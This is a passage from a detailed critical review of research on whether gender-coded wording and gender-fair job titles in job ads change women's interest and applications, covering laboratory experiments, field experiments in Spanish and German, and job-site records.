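
Gaucher and colleagues first counted masculine-coded words in ads for 11 occupations, from plumber (1 percent women) to administrative assistant (97 percent women), and found more of them in ads for mostly male jobs. To check that the result wasn't peculiar to those occupations, they counted again in ads for student work placements, grouped by the university faculty whose students the employer wanted. Ads aimed at mostly male faculties, such as engineering, averaged 1.12 percent masculine-coded words, and ads aimed at mostly female ones, such as arts, averaged 0.91 percent, a difference of about half a word in a 250-word ad. The share of feminine-coded words was almost the same in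 both groups, at 0.67 and 0.65 percent.

The researchers preferred social dominance theory to social role theory because feminine wording didn't differ between ads for men's and women's jobs. But they concede in a footnote that social dominance theory might also predict more feminine-coded words in ads for women's jobs, so no result for feminine wording could have counted against that theory.

The first count also gives some support to social role theory, which predicts that ads for more heavily male occupations will have fewer feminine-coded words. The researchers found this trend when they ranked the occupations by their share of men instead of sorting them into two groups. Chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong about 6 percent of the time, just over the usual limit of 5 percent.

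### Three experiments with students

Gaucher and colleagues wrote ads of 70 to 115 words for six jobs. Two were mostly male (engineer and plumber), two mostly female (nurse and administrative assistant) and two neither (real estate agent and retail sales manager). Each ad had a masculine-coded and a feminine-coded version.

In the first experiment, 43 psychology students each read three masculine-coded and three feminine-coded ads and estimated how many women worked in the job and at the company. Their estimates averaged 43 percent women for the masculine-coded ads and 49 percent for the feminine-coded ones. (Both figures look about two percentage points too low, because the researchers seem to have divided by the 21 points on the scale instead of the 20 steps between them, but the gap is six percentage points either way.) The job itself affected the estimates far more, as the students guessed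 that women made up 20 percent of the workers in the mostly male jobs and 59 percent in the mostly female ones.

The second experiment used the same ads to measure appeal. 63 women and 33 men rated statements such as "This job looks interesting" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Women gave the masculine-coded jobs an average of 4.16 and the feminine-coded ones 4.50. The effect was about the same in ads for engineers as in ads for nurses.

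In the third experiment, 118 women each read either a masculine-coded or a feminine-coded ad for a real estate agent, so none could compare the two styles. The job has no strong association with either sex. The masculine-coded ad scored 3.86 and the feminine-coded ad 4.34. A smaller supplementary test, which the paper mentions only in a footnote, produced a similar gap.

| Women's ratings of appeal (1–7) | Women | Masculine-coded | Feminine-coded | Gap |
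|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six ads each | 63 | 4.16 | 4.50 | 0.34 |
| One ad each | 118 | 3.86 | 4.34 | 0.48 |
| Six ads each, supplementary test | 36 | 3.89 | 4.31 | 0.42 |

If one woman were picked at random from each group in the one-ad experiment, the woman who had read the feminine-coded ad would give the higher rating about 62 percent of the time. If wording made no difference, the figure would be 50 percent.

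The three gaps are reassuringly similar, but each estimate is very imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap of 0.48 runs from about 0.06, which is almost no gap, to 0.90. Even if the true gap were 0.48, an experiment with 118 women would detect it only about 60 percent of the time. Experiments this small tend to exaggerate the effects they find, because only a large gap can reach statistical significance.

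### The men's ratings

The second experiment doesn't really support Gaucher and colleagues' conclusion that wording mainly affects women and that men have only a slight preference for masculine-coded ads. Men rated the masculine-coded jobs 4.61 and the feminine-coded ones 4.22, a gap of 0.39, which is slightly larger than the women's. It missed statistical significance because there were only 33 men. When the students ranked the six jobs, women placed the masculine-coded ones half a rank lower on average, and men placed them half a rank higher.

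Gaucher's doctoral thesis, *Institutional-level Contributors to Inequality*, on which the paper is based, says more plainly that the men preferred the masculine-coded ads. But the 37 men in the supplementary test showed no significant preference.

If masculine-coded wording attracts men as strongly as it puts off women, both effects lower the female share of applicants.

### Belonging and skill

Masculine-coded wording might put women off by making them doubt either that they would fit in or that they could do the job well. Gaucher and colleagues tested both explanations in the one-ad experiment. They measured anticipated belonging with statements such as "I could fit in well at this company" and perceived skill with statements such as "I could perform well at this job".

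Belonging was lower for the masculine-coded ad (3.71 against 4.09), while perceived skill hardly differed (4.89 against 4.99). The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate step. It multiplies two estimates, here in standardised units:

effect through belonging = (effect of wording on belonging) × (link between belonging and appeal) = −0.19 × 0.67 = −0.13

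The total effect of wording on appeal was −0.21, so on this analysis more than half of it passed through belonging. The same calculation for skill gives an effect close to zero (−0.04 × 0.15 = −0.006).

The second number in the multiplication, the estimated effect of belonging on appeal, is the weak point because the researchers randomised only the wording. They measured belonging and appeal by asking each woman about both within minutes. A woman who likes the sound of a job for any reason will probably also say that she would fit in. The analysis could therefore give much the same result if wording first changed how much she liked the job, and liking it made her feel that she would belong.

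The finding on skill is also uncertain, because an experiment with 118 women can't rule out an effect on perceived skill as large as the one on belonging. Belonging is a plausible explanation, but a proper test would have to change readers' sense of belonging independently of the wording, for instance by telling some of them that half of the company's staff are women.

### Forty times the real difference

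The masculine-coded test ads had nearly nine times the density of masculine-coded words found in real ads for mostly male jobs. The feminine-coded ads were just as extreme in the opposite direction, which made the comparison even more unusual.

| Ads | Masculine-coded words (%) | Feminine-coded words (%) | Masculine minus feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ads, masculine version | 8.40 | 0.00 | 8.40 |
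| Test ads, feminine version | 0.15 | 6.86 | −6.71 |
| Real ads, mostly male jobs | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Real ads, mostly female jobs | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.03 |

The two test versions differ by 15.1 points in the last column, about 40 times the 0.37-point difference between real ads for mostly male and mostly female jobs.

If the effect shrank in proportion to the amount of coded wording, the gap of 0.48 in women's ratings would become about 0.01 on the seven-point scale, far too small to matter to any employer. Nobody knows whether it does. The first one or two coded words might produce most of the effect, so that real ads could have nearly the full effect, or readers might notice nothing until an ad is full of such words.

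Gaucher and colleagues argue in their defence that some real ads do reach 8 percent, though they admit these may be outliers. They also argue that the total "dose" is comparable, because their participants read at most six ads while a job seeker may read dozens or hundreds.

A simple count supports the second defence. A student in the six-ad experiments saw roughly 23 masculine-coded words, while someone who reads fifty real 250-word ads for mostly male jobs sees about 120. But that reader also sees about 70 feminine-coded words, spread over 12,500 words of text, and the masculine-coded test ads had no feminine-coded words.

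The dose argument also changes what the experiments are evidence for. If a woman slowly loses interest in engineering through the combined effect of fifty ads, one employer would gain almost nothing by rewriting one ad, but changing every employer's ads might matter.

### A change of words or a change of job

Some of the differences between the test ads go beyond tone, as these phrases from the two versions show:

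| Job | Feminine-coded version | Masculine-coded version |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | "Collaborates well, in a team environment" | "Ability to perform individually in a competitive environment" |
| Retail sales manager | "We nurture and support our employees" | "We will challenge our employees" |
| Administrative assistant | "a great work/life balance" | "impressive salaries" |

An engineer who works in a team has a different job from one who works alone against rivals. A reader who cares about work-life balance has a good reason to prefer the ad that mentions it, even if she infers nothing about the sex of the staff. If the women in the sample cared more about such things on average than the men did, the experiment would produce the same ratings even if gender coding itself had no effect.

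This objection also applies to the real estate ad, though less strongly. In both versions, beginners are welcome and will get help learning to sell. But the feminine-coded version offers an "excellent" compensation package, while the masculine-coded version offers a "competitive" one, which many job seekers would take to mean lower pay.

How an employer should edit an AI draft depends on which of the two explanations is right. If readers respond to tone, replacing *determined* with *committed* should help. If they respond to information about working conditions, that change won't help, and the employer would do better to state whether the job involves teamwork and what support new staff get.

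### Adjectives and verbs

Born and Taris (2010), in *The impact of the wording of employment advertisements on students' inclination*, asked whether the grammatical form of a requirement matters as well as the trait it names. They compared profiles of the ideal candidate that used nouns and adjectives with profiles that used verbs. An ad can ask for a leader, for example, or for someone who leads a team. Born and Taris expected women to be put off less by masculine profiles that used verbs, because verbs describe what a person does rather than what she is.

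*When Job Ads Turn You Down* (Wille and Derous, 2017) reports that women preferred the feminine profile to the masculine one only when the profiles described traits, not behaviour. The results did not support the same effect in men. If that is right, word lists miss an important distinction between traits and behaviour, because a stem such as *lead-* matches both *leader* and *leads*.

Wille and Derous could not reproduce the pattern in ratings of attraction. They studied final-year master's students at a Belgian university and looked for a trait that women think men see them as lacking, rather than using masculine-coded words. A pilot survey pointed to emotional stability. In the first experiment, 218 women read ads that asked for either a calm person or an outgoing one, each worded once as a trait ("You are calm/not nervous") and once as behaviour ("You keep calm in stressful situations").

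On a five-point scale, women rated jobs that required calm at 3.39 and jobs that required an outgoing person at 3.62. They slightly preferred requirements worded as behaviour to those worded as traits (3.55 to 3.45). This preference was about equally strong for both requirements, so describing behaviour did not raise ratings more for the one that touched on a stereotype.

In the second experiment, 105 women and 78 men read two ads for the same job, one asking for a calm person and one for calm behaviour, and chose which to apply for. The researchers counted participants as qualified if they scored in the calmer half of the sample on a personality test.

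| Share of those choosing the ad who were qualified (%) | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| "You are calm" | 31 | 78 |
| "You keep calm" | 41 | 76 |

Wille and Derous conclude that the trait wording discourages qualified women. This is hard to infer from their design, because everyone had to pick one of the two ads and could not decline to apply. The large gap between women and men in the table mostly reflects who scored as calm on the test, which did not depend on the ads' wording. Only the difference between 31 and 41 percent could come from the wording, and with 105 women, a gap that size could easily arise by chance.

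### Male and female recruiters

If masculine-coded words put women off by suggesting that a workplace is mostly male, evidence that women work there should weaken the effect. Hentschel, Braun and colleagues tested this in Germany in *Sounds like a fit!*, varying both the wording of ads and the recruiter's sex. The ads were for career development programmes rather than jobs, and these programmes prepare people for leadership positions.

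In the first experiment, 163 female and 166 male students watched a video of an actor playing a recruiter. The women then rated how likely they were to apply, from 1 to 7:

| Wording | Male recruiter | Female recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine-coded | 2.63 | 3.02 |
| Feminine-coded | 3.36 | 2.78 |

Masculine-coded wording lowered women's interest by 0.73 points when the recruiter was male but made no significant difference when the recruiter was female. Anticipated belonging followed the same pattern, as the belonging explanation predicts.

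The videos differed in more than their wording. The actors delivered the masculine-coded text in a deeper, tougher voice, so women might have reacted to a man putting on a tough voice rather than to the words. The fictitious organisation was also called the Andreas Reichle foundation in one version and the Andrea Reichle foundation in the other.

In their second experiment, Hentschel and colleagues removed the voices and used photographs and speech bubbles. The participants were 261 employed women and 284 employed men with an average age of 45, so this experiment best addresses the complaint that these studies only test students. Women rated their intention to apply at 3.48 after masculine-coded wording and 4.00 after feminine-coded wording. They rated their anticipated belonging at 3.81 and 4.33, respectively. These gaps of about half a point are close to those in the Canadian experiments.

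This time the recruiter's sex made no significant difference to the effect of wording. The researchers then split the women by age and found the earlier pattern again among the 90 who were under 40. That comparison had about 22 women for each combination of wording and recruiter, and the researchers made it after the main one had shown no significant difference. The second experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that wording affects women than that a female recruiter cancels the effect.

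Neither experiment found that wording affected men's interest. The two included 450 men in total, compared with 33 in the Canadian experiment, so their evidence is stronger, and it makes the mirror-image pattern there look more like chance.

### Start-ups and established firms

*Does gendered wording in job advertisements deter women from joining start-ups?* (Seong and Parker, 2023) repeated the Canadian experiments and added a comparison between start-ups and established firms. Women found masculine-coded ads less appealing when the employer was a start-up, but the original finding did not replicate for established firms.

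They attribute the difference to positive expectancy violation, the psychological term for a pleasant surprise. Presumably women expect a start-up to have a masculine culture, so a supportive-sounding ad stands out, while the same ad from an established firm mostly matches what they already assume.

This is a serious problem for the 2011 result because the original ads described a hospital, an engineering firm with many clients and a corporate office, and mentioned no start-ups. These employers are much closer to the established firms, for which the replication failed. A significant result for start-ups and a non-significant one for established firms doesn't prove that the two differ, since the second effect may have been too small to detect. But anyone applying the 2011 finding to ordinary employers is relying on a result that did not replicate for established firms.

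### Tests with a neutral version

The experiments by Gaucher and colleagues compared masculine-coded ads with feminine-coded ones but not with neutral ones, so their results can't show whether masculine-coded words put women off or feminine-coded words attract them. The German experiments also lacked neutral ads, though a small pretest for the first of them hints that the feminine-coded words may have had the larger effect. Eighteen female students rated each word from −3 (masculine) to 3 (feminine). The feminine-coded words averaged 0.86, while the masculine-coded words averaged only −0.30, which is barely masculine.

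An employer who wants a neutral ad can remove masculine-coded words without replacing them. This will help if those words repel women, but not if women are instead attracted by feminine-coded words.

*Debiasing job ads by replacing masculine language increases gender diversity* (He and Kang, 2025) compares the original and rewritten versions of the investment firm's ad in a laboratory experiment. UCLA Anderson Review's *Removing Words With Gender Bias in Job Ads*, which describes an earlier version of the paper, reports nearly 700 participants. More of them found the job appealing after reading the rewrite, and women were more likely to say they would apply.

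The amount of gendered wording was also realistic, because a real firm could publish either version. This is the best laboratory evidence that such wording can matter in the amounts found in real ads.

Men who said being a man mattered less to them also preferred the rewrite, while those with a strong male identity were less likely to. An ad that appeals more to women and to many men will attract more applicants, but the share of women will rise only if women respond more strongly than men.

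Women and many men preferred the rewrite, so it may just have been a more inviting ad. It asked for an "interest in capital markets" instead of a "passion" for them, which could appeal to anyone who isn't passionate about finance. In another test with a neutral version, an experiment with about 2,500 job seekers, Castilla and Rho found no significant effect on whether women applied, according to Women In Academia Report's *Study Finds That Altering Gender-Based Language in Job Postings Does Little* (2023).

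In earlier work, He and Kang also showed participants examples of masculine-coded words and asked whether such words would affect their decision to apply. More than half of the women and a third of the nearly 400 men said the words would make them less likely to apply, according to UCLA Anderson Review. This is weak evidence about behaviour because the question drew participants' attention to the words.

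### From ratings to applications

The main strength of all these experiments is that they randomly assign readers to different versions of an ad. If readers of one version rate a job lower, something in that version must be the cause, not the pay, the occupation or the kind of person who happened to see the ad. Researchers can rarely be that certain when they study records of real applications.

A drawback of these experiments is that participants give nothing up when they rate a job as unappealing. A student who rates a plumbing job this way was probably never going to be a plumber. Gaucher and colleagues point out that real job seekers might read more closely, because they want the right job, or might ignore the tone and apply to everything in their field.

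The samples also had little ethnic diversity. At least 97 percent of participants in the Belgian experiments belonged to the ethnic majority, and 98 percent of the German employees were white. *Removing masculine defaults in the hiring process* (Cheryan and Muragishi, 2025), a commentary on He and Kang's paper, calls for research on whether masculine defaults in hiring affect some groups of women and men differently from others.

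A gap of half a point on a seven-point scale could mean a large drop in applications from women or no drop at all. If women's ratings in the one-ad experiment form a bell curve around each average, and a woman applies only if she would rate the job above 6, then about 7 percent of women would apply after reading the feminine-coded ad and 3 percent after reading the masculine-coded one. The employer would lose more than half of its female applicants. But this assumes that the wording lowers every woman's rating by the same amount. If it lowers only the ratings of women who wouldn't have applied anyway, the average could fall just as far with no loss of applicants.

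## Field experiments with the wording of live ads

A field experiment randomly varies the wording of live ads and counts who applies, so it can show whether women, who rate masculine-coded ads lower in the laboratory, also apply to them less often. The two main field experiments on gender-fair forms, one in Spanish and one in German, found no overall effect on women's applications, though each found an increase for some ads. There is much less field research on coded words in English, which matter most for a model drafting ads in English.

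### What random assignment adds

Ads for engineers and ads for nurses differ in more than their wording, so comparing who applies to each can't isolate the effect of the words. If a coin toss decides which of 2,000 ads get new wording, both groups will have about the same mix of jobs, salaries and employers. A difference in applicants too large to be due to chance must then come from the wording. Field experiments also study people who want a job, unlike most students in laboratory studies.

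Researchers can randomly assign the wording to each reader or to each ad. If they assign it by reader, people see different versions of the same ad, so the job is identical. If they assign it by ad across a whole job board, the jobs in each group match only on average, but the researchers can also measure how ads affect one another.

Some field experiments change the grammatical form of job titles, and others change the qualifications listed. Neither kind provides much evidence about how replacing words such as *competitive* or *determined* affects who applies.

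### Gender-fair Spanish on a tech job board

*Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments* (2023, revised February 2026) describes an experiment that Del Carpio and Fujiwara ran with Get on Board, a job board for the Latin American tech sector. Employers submitted 2,535 ads between April and November 2020. The site edited about half of them, chosen at random, into gender-fair Spanish.

Spanish ads traditionally use the masculine form, such as *ingeniero* for an engineer of either sex. The site's editors first tried to avoid such forms, for instance by changing "if you are dynamic" to "if you are a dynamic person", because *persona* applies to both sexes. Where they couldn't, they printed both endings with the feminine one first, as in *ingeniera/o*. The site told employers when it had selected an ad for editing, and they withdrew only two of the 1,242 selected ads from the experiment.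 Job seekers didn't know about the editing, so they probably assumed that employers had chosen the wording.

The analysis covers 2,201 ads from 792 companies. The average ad attracted about 38 men and 9 women. Many of the unedited ads already avoided masculine forms. Editing raised the share of ads with no gendered words in the title, job description or requirements from 44 percent to more than 85 percent.

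Women made up 14.6 percent of the applicants to an average unedited ad. Gender-fair wording changed that share by −0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.69 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −1.5 to 1.3 points, so a large overall effect is very unlikely.

Del Carpio and Fujiwara then looked for spillovers, where the effect of one ad's wording depends on the wording of the ads around it. They defined an ad's neighbours as the ads for similar jobs that appeared up to three days before or after it, since job seekers would probably see these in the same search results. If an ad had seven neighbours and the editors had changed three of them, its share of edited neighbours was 43 percent. This share was also random, so ads with few edited neighbours were for the same kinds of jobs as ads with many.

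| Ads, by share of edited neighbours | Average share edited (%) | Effect on women's share of applicants (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | about 20 | +3.7 | 1.5 |
| Middle half | about 50 | −1.6 | 0.9 |
| Highest quarter | about 80 | −0.9 | 1.3 |

Among ads with few edited neighbours, gender-fair wording raised women's share of applicants by a quarter. The 3.7-point estimate understates the effect of actually changing the wording, because many comparison ads were already gender-fair. Adjusting for this raises the estimate to about 9 points, though an effect as small as 1.5 points is also plausible.

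The three effects in the table average out to about zero:

0.25 × 3.7 − 0.5 × 1.6 − 0.25 × 0.9 = −0.1

The two negative estimates are small enough to be due to chance, and it would be odd if gender-fair wording discouraged women from applying once it became common. If both effects were zero, the overall effect would be about +0.9 points, still inside the confidence interval. The data are therefore compatible with an effect that fades to zero as more ads adopt the wording.

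The extra women don't seem to have come from other ads. Unedited ads got no smaller share of women when more of the neighbouring ads used gender-fair wording, so Del Carpio and Fujiwara think the edited ads generated new applications. But the evidence on numbers is weaker than on shares. Among ads with few edited neighbours, the number of women applying rose by roughly a fifth and the number of men fell slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. Employers recorded a hire for only 508 ads, too few to show reliably whether more women got jobs.

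### Wording as a signal about the employer

Del Carpio and Fujiwara explain the pattern by treating gender-fair wording as a signal. A woman who sees *ingeniera/o* in a list of masculine titles may infer that this employer employs more women or offers flexible hours. If nearly every ad uses the form, she learns nothing from it about any particular employer.

Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle (2026), in *The Gender of Opportunity*, set out the same idea mathematically for German job titles. They assume that some employers have an inclusive culture and that these employers are more likely to use gender-fair titles. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

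belief after a gender-fair title = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here *p* is the reader's estimate, before she sees the title, of the probability that the employer is inclusive, *a* is the share of inclusive employers who use gender-fair titles, and *b* is the share of other employers who do. If *a* is 60 percent and *b* is 10 percent, a reader who starts at 30 percent moves to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.07) = 72 percent. If all employers use gender-fair titles, *a* and *b* are both 100 percent and she stays at 30 percent.

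The effect also depends on where she starts:

| Belief before seeing the title (%) | After a masculine title (%) | After a gender-fair title (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 24 |
| 30 | 16 | 72 |
| 90 | 80 | 98 |

If she considers only employers that are more likely than not to be inclusive, the title changes her decision only in the middle row. She rules out the employer in the first row and considers it in the last, whatever the title.

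The signal is informative only if inclusive employers use such titles more often. To test this, Gorny and colleagues asked 178 people with hiring experience to choose the wording of an ad, and participants could earn a bonus if it attracted an applicant. Those who supported gender equality more strongly were more likely to choose a gender-fair title, even after accounting for how many applicants they expected it to attract. This gives the assumption some support, although a recruiter's views may not reflect the company's culture. On Get on Board, the signal was in a sense false, because ads were edited at random, regardless of the employer.

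In a second experiment, in 2022, Del Carpio and Fujiwara surveyed 546 women who had trained at Laboratoria, a nonprofit that prepares Latin American women for tech jobs. Each woman rated two invented ads, one in the masculine form and one in gender-fair wording, in random order. Gender-fair wording raised willingness to apply by 0.54 points, from a base of 5.2, on a scale from 0 to 10. It also led the women to expect a more inclusive culture, a better work-life balance and more female staff at the company. Their ratings of whether they met the requirements hardly changed, which suggests that the wording affected their view of the employer more than their view of their own qualifications.

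The order of the ads made a large difference. For the first ad, when the women had nothing to compare it with, gender-fair wording lowered their willingness to apply by a statistically insignificant 0.27 points. For the second ad, the same kind of wording raised their willingness by 1.28 points. This pattern would be expected if gender-fair wording works as a signal by contrast with other ads.

But the women might also have noticed the change of wording at the second ad, guessed what the survey was about and answered accordingly. Del Carpio and Fujiwara reply that such guessing should also have made women more willing to apply to ads with a diversity statement, and those statements had little effect. This is only partly reassuring, because the grammatical form always changed between the two ads, while the presence of a diversity statement stayed the same about half the time, so the change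 in grammar was easier to notice.

They use the same reasoning to explain why bans on openly asking for men had clear effects in China and Austria, where only a minority of ads had done so.

### A three-character change to German titles

Gorny and colleagues ran their field experiment with Workwise, a German job platform, between September 2021 and November 2022. They changed only the job title in each ad, for example from *Entwickler* (developer, masculine) to *Entwickler:in*. The new titles appeared on the partner websites where Workwise also advertises its jobs. The analysis covers 1,898 ads in three categories.

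Across all the ads, gender-fair titles had no significant effect on the number of women who applied or on their share of applicants. In business and management, however, gender-fair titles drew an estimated 2.4 more women per ad than masculine titles, which averaged 4.9. Gorny and colleagues describe this as an increase of nearly 50 percent. They found no effect on women's applications in marketing and sales or in IT overall, and no significant loss of male applicants in any category.

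The figure of 50 percent is probably too high. It comes from a Tobit model, which treats a count of zero as if the underlying level of interest could be below zero. The model's coefficient measures the change in that underlying level, which is larger than the change in actual applications. About 71 percent of all the ads had at least one female applicant, and multiplying by that share gives a rough correction:

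2.4 × 0.71 = 1.7 more women per ad, or about 35 percent

The simple averages in *Online Appendix for The Gender of Opportunity* (Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle, 2026) raise a bigger doubt. They count applications from both sexes:

| Job category | Women among workers (%) | Applications, masculine title | Applications, gender-fair title | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT and development | 16 | 15.2 | 14.5 | −4 |
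| Business and management | 44 | 10.7 | 12.9 | +20 |
| Marketing and sales | 54 | 16.7 | 13.1 | −22 |

The fall in marketing was as large as the rise in business. Women's applications followed the same pattern before any adjustment, with about 2.1 more women per ad in business and 2.1 fewer in marketing. Both results were just short of statistical significance (p-values of about 0.08 and 0.07). After Gorny and colleagues adjusted for differences between employers and ads, the business result became significant and the marketing result shrank to about 0.9 fewer women per ad.

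The signalling account doesn't explain why a gender-fair title would deter women from marketing jobs. If the drop in marketing is due to chance, then differences of about two women per ad can arise by chance in this experiment, and the rise in business could be due to chance too.

### How far to trust the subgroup results

When an experiment finds no overall effect, testing several subgroups makes a false positive more likely. If there is no real effect, the probability that at least one of three separate tests is significant at the usual 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. The German result for business and management only just passes the 5 percent threshold and would fail a standard correction for three tests.

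The result is more credible because Gorny and colleagues registered the three categories, and their plan to analyse each one separately, before the experiment. Women's clicks on business ads also rose, but this is weak additional evidence because more clicks lead to more applications. In a later laboratory experiment with 136 students, women also selected more business ads with gender-fair titles, though that result was only marginally significant. The women didn't look at those titles for longer, which suggests that the titles did more than attract attention.

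However, Gorny and colleagues had not predicted which category would show an effect. Their explanation is that women's expectations were too pessimistic in IT and already favourable in marketing. The same model could have explained an effect in marketing instead, by placing expectations there in the middle range. Women's applications also rose for IT jobs at companies outside the IT industry, but this result narrowly missed significance and came from an analysis done after the planned ones.

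The two groups of ads also differ surprisingly in size, with 1,004 masculine titles and 894 gender-fair ones. If each ad had an equal chance of getting either kind of title, a split this uneven would occur only about 1 percent of the time. Gorny and colleagues dropped ads that never went online, and they may have lost more from one group than the other. The groups look similar on almost every measured characteristic, so the imbalance may not have mattered much.

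The spillover result from Get on Board is more convincing. The gap between ads with few edited neighbours and the others is itself statistically significant, and the share of edited neighbours was random. The pattern disappeared when Del Carpio and Fujiwara repeated the analysis with "neighbours" that appeared one or two months later, as it should if the spillover is real, because job seekers could not yet have seen those ads.

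Still, the paper's first version, *Do Gender-Neutral Job Ads Promote Diversity?* (Del Carpio and Fujiwara, 2023), reported an effect in a different subgroup. According to its abstract, gender-fair wording attracted a larger share of women to non-remote jobs in fields where female participation was not too low. The 2026 revision reports no clear difference between remote and non-remote jobs. Dividing the same ads in several ways makes it more likely that one division will show an effect by chance, so the spillover result needs a second experiment to confirm it.

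The two studies are also harder to reconcile than Gorny and colleagues suggest. They attribute the lack of an effect in IT in Germany to extreme male dominance. But the ads on Get on Board were also for tech jobs, where women made up about one in seven applicants, and some of those ads did benefit from gender-fair wording. Perhaps the wording stood out more there. But a theory that can explain both an effect and its absence in such similar jobs is hard to test without directly measuring what women expect from each employer.

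The overall results are the safest guide for an employer choosing a job title in German or Spanish. A gender-fair form probably won't change the applicant pool much, and there is little evidence that it deters men from applying.

### Clicks on German job titles

Data from ordinary use of a job site look more favourable to gender-fair titles. Hetjens and Hartmann (2024), in *Effects of gender sensitive language in job listings*, examined which ads people viewed on StepStone, a large recruitment site. Ads with some kinds of gender-fair title had a higher proportion of female viewers, and the link was strongest for titles with the feminine ending *-in*.

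They also describe an analysis of 280,000 job titles by the Swiss agency Jobchannel, in which gender-fair titles got considerably more views than masculine ones. The most successful form used a slash, as in *Lehrer/in* (teacher). The analysis didn't account for the viewers' sex, so the extra views could have come from men.

In both datasets, employers chose their own titles. Those who write *Lehrer/in* may also be more likely to offer part-time work or to advertise jobs that more women want, and either could attract female viewers whatever the title. In the German experiment, where titles were assigned at random, gender-fair forms had almost no effect on women's clicks across all the ads. This suggests that differences between employers and their jobs explain at least some of the pattern on StepStone.

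### Fewer and clearer requirements

Changing the stated requirements has had clearer effects than changing the grammar. In *Words matter*, Abraham, Hallermeier and Stein (2024) tested whether women are more likely than men to hold back when an ad lists many qualifications. They randomly showed 60,000 people one of two versions of ads for more than 600 corporate jobs at Uber. One version left out optional and superfluous qualifications.

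In this experiment, shorter requirements raised applications by 7 percent. The increase was similar for men and women, so the balance between the sexes changed little.

Coffman, Collis and Kulkarni (2024), in *Whether to Apply*, studied ambiguity about the qualifications a job requires. According to Del Carpio and Fujiwara, a statement that removed the ambiguity raised the share of qualified women who applied by 28 percentage points, from 6 percent. The effect is large, but the participants had already shown interest in the work, so it doesn't indicate how many more women such a statement would attract if added to an ordinary ad. The figure also covers only women, whose share of applicants would rise only if clearer requirements increased men's applications by a smaller proportion.

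In Wiles and Horton's example, a GPT-3.5 draft included skill requirements that the employer hadn't mentioned. If such additions discourage people as Uber's superfluous qualifications did, the employer would lose applicants of both sexes, even if none of the added words were masculine-coded.

### Coded trait words in English ads

The Spanish and German experiments have little direct bearing on job ads that a language model drafts in English, where most job titles have no gender. The model still chooses between words like *determined* and *committed*, but neither experiment varied such words.

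The German ads offer a little indirect evidence. Gorny and colleagues counted the agentic and communal words in each ad, using the lists behind the German checking tool FührMINT. Neither count significantly predicted how many women applied. If anything, ads with more agentic words had slightly more female applicants. But the researchers didn't assign these words at random and included the counts only to adjust for differences between ads, so differences between the jobs could hide an effect of the words.

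He and Kang ran the live test that comes closest to an employer rewriting a masculine-coded English draft. Besides their laboratory experiment, they had the Canadian investment firm publish its rewritten ad. One change replaced "entrepreneurial spirit" with "willingness to pursue new and creative ideas", according to Cheryan and Muragishi, who consider the use of live postings a major strength of the research.

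UCLA Anderson Review, describing an earlier version of the paper, reports that the firm used the original ad for 22 months and the rewrite for 10. The proportion of women relative to men rose by 4 percent, and total applicants also rose. The additional men tended to have less typically male names, which He and Kang use as a rough indicator of how strongly men identify with being male.

It isn't clear whether "4 percent" means four percentage points or a relative increase of 4 percent. The data cover just over 3,000 applicants. If they applied at a steady rate and about a third were women, chance alone would typically shift the female share by almost two points between the two periods. A rise of four points would then be fairly strong evidence of a real change, but a relative rise of 4 percent, or a little over one point, could easily be due to chance.

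Even a real change might not come from the wording. The firm did not randomly assign applicants to see one ad or the other, so anything else that differed between the two periods could be responsible, such as the job market or the firm's recruiting at universities. A more inviting ad would probably attract more applicants of both sexes, but so would a busier hiring season. The firm could have avoided this problem by choosing between the two versions at random each month.

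Castilla and Rho randomised gender-coded wording in English in a field experiment reported in *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process* (2023), and found no significant effect on whether women applied. This experiment is the most direct test of the kind of wording counted in audits of AI drafts, though it did not use drafts from a language model.

Burn, Firoozi and colleagues (2022), in *Help Really Wanted?*, built ads for administrative assistants, retail workers and security guards with language from real job ads, to test whether age stereotypes affect who applies. Researchers could make tests of gendered wording more realistic in the same way, by taking coded phrases from actual AI drafts and using them as often as the models do.

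## Application records and labour-force statistics

Few field experiments have changed the gender-coded words in English job ads, but job sites record how people respond to ads whose wording already differs. In those records, women are only very slightly more likely than men to respond to feminine-coded ads. Night shifts, travel and explicit requests for men are associated with much larger differences between men's and women's responses. A study of 28.6 million UK ads reports that feminine-coded wording lowers women's share of the workforce, but its method can't support that conclusion.

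### Castilla and Rho's records

For *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*, Castilla and Rho obtained two years of data from a North American recruiting site. The data covered 296,000 U.S. job ads, 487,000 people who viewed them and more than 590,000 inquiries those people sent to recruiters. An inquiry is a request to learn more about a job, so it comes before an application.

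Castilla and Rho inferred each job seeker's sex from their first name and gave each ad a femininity score. Words such as *helpful* and *flexible* counted as feminine, and *strong* and *aggressive* as masculine. They then tested whether women responded to higher-scoring ads more than men did, after adjusting for other factors.

More feminine wording was associated with only a slight increase in women's inquiries relative to men's. According to MIT Sloan, when an ad's score for feminine wording was one standard deviation higher (the typical distance between an ad and the average), a woman's probability of inquiring was 0.3 percent higher relative to a man's. If an ad draws inquiries from 40 women and 60 men, making it one standard deviation more feminine would raise the number of women to 40.12 and their share to 40.07 percent. Even going from a very masculine ad to a very feminine one, four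 standard deviations apart, would add only about 0.3 percentage points to women's share.

The result is statistically significant because the sample is large. With 590,000 inquiries, chance typically moves the overall female share by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the study could detect differences far too small for an employer to notice. The recruiter's sex made almost no difference either. In the INFORMS press release *New research finds altering language of job descriptions may not help organizations* (2023), Castilla calls the findings "unexpected".

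The employers chose their own wording, so the 0.3 percent isn't a clean measure of its effect. Ads for jobs that women already prefer probably contain more feminine-coded words, and unless the adjustments fully removed that pattern, the estimate is too high. Errors in the data would tend to pull the estimate towards zero, because first names sometimes indicate the wrong gender and a word score is a crude measure of tone. But these errors would have to be very large to hide an important effect. If the true figure were five times as large, a change of one standard deviation would still raise the female share in the example by less than half a point.

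### The follow-up experiment

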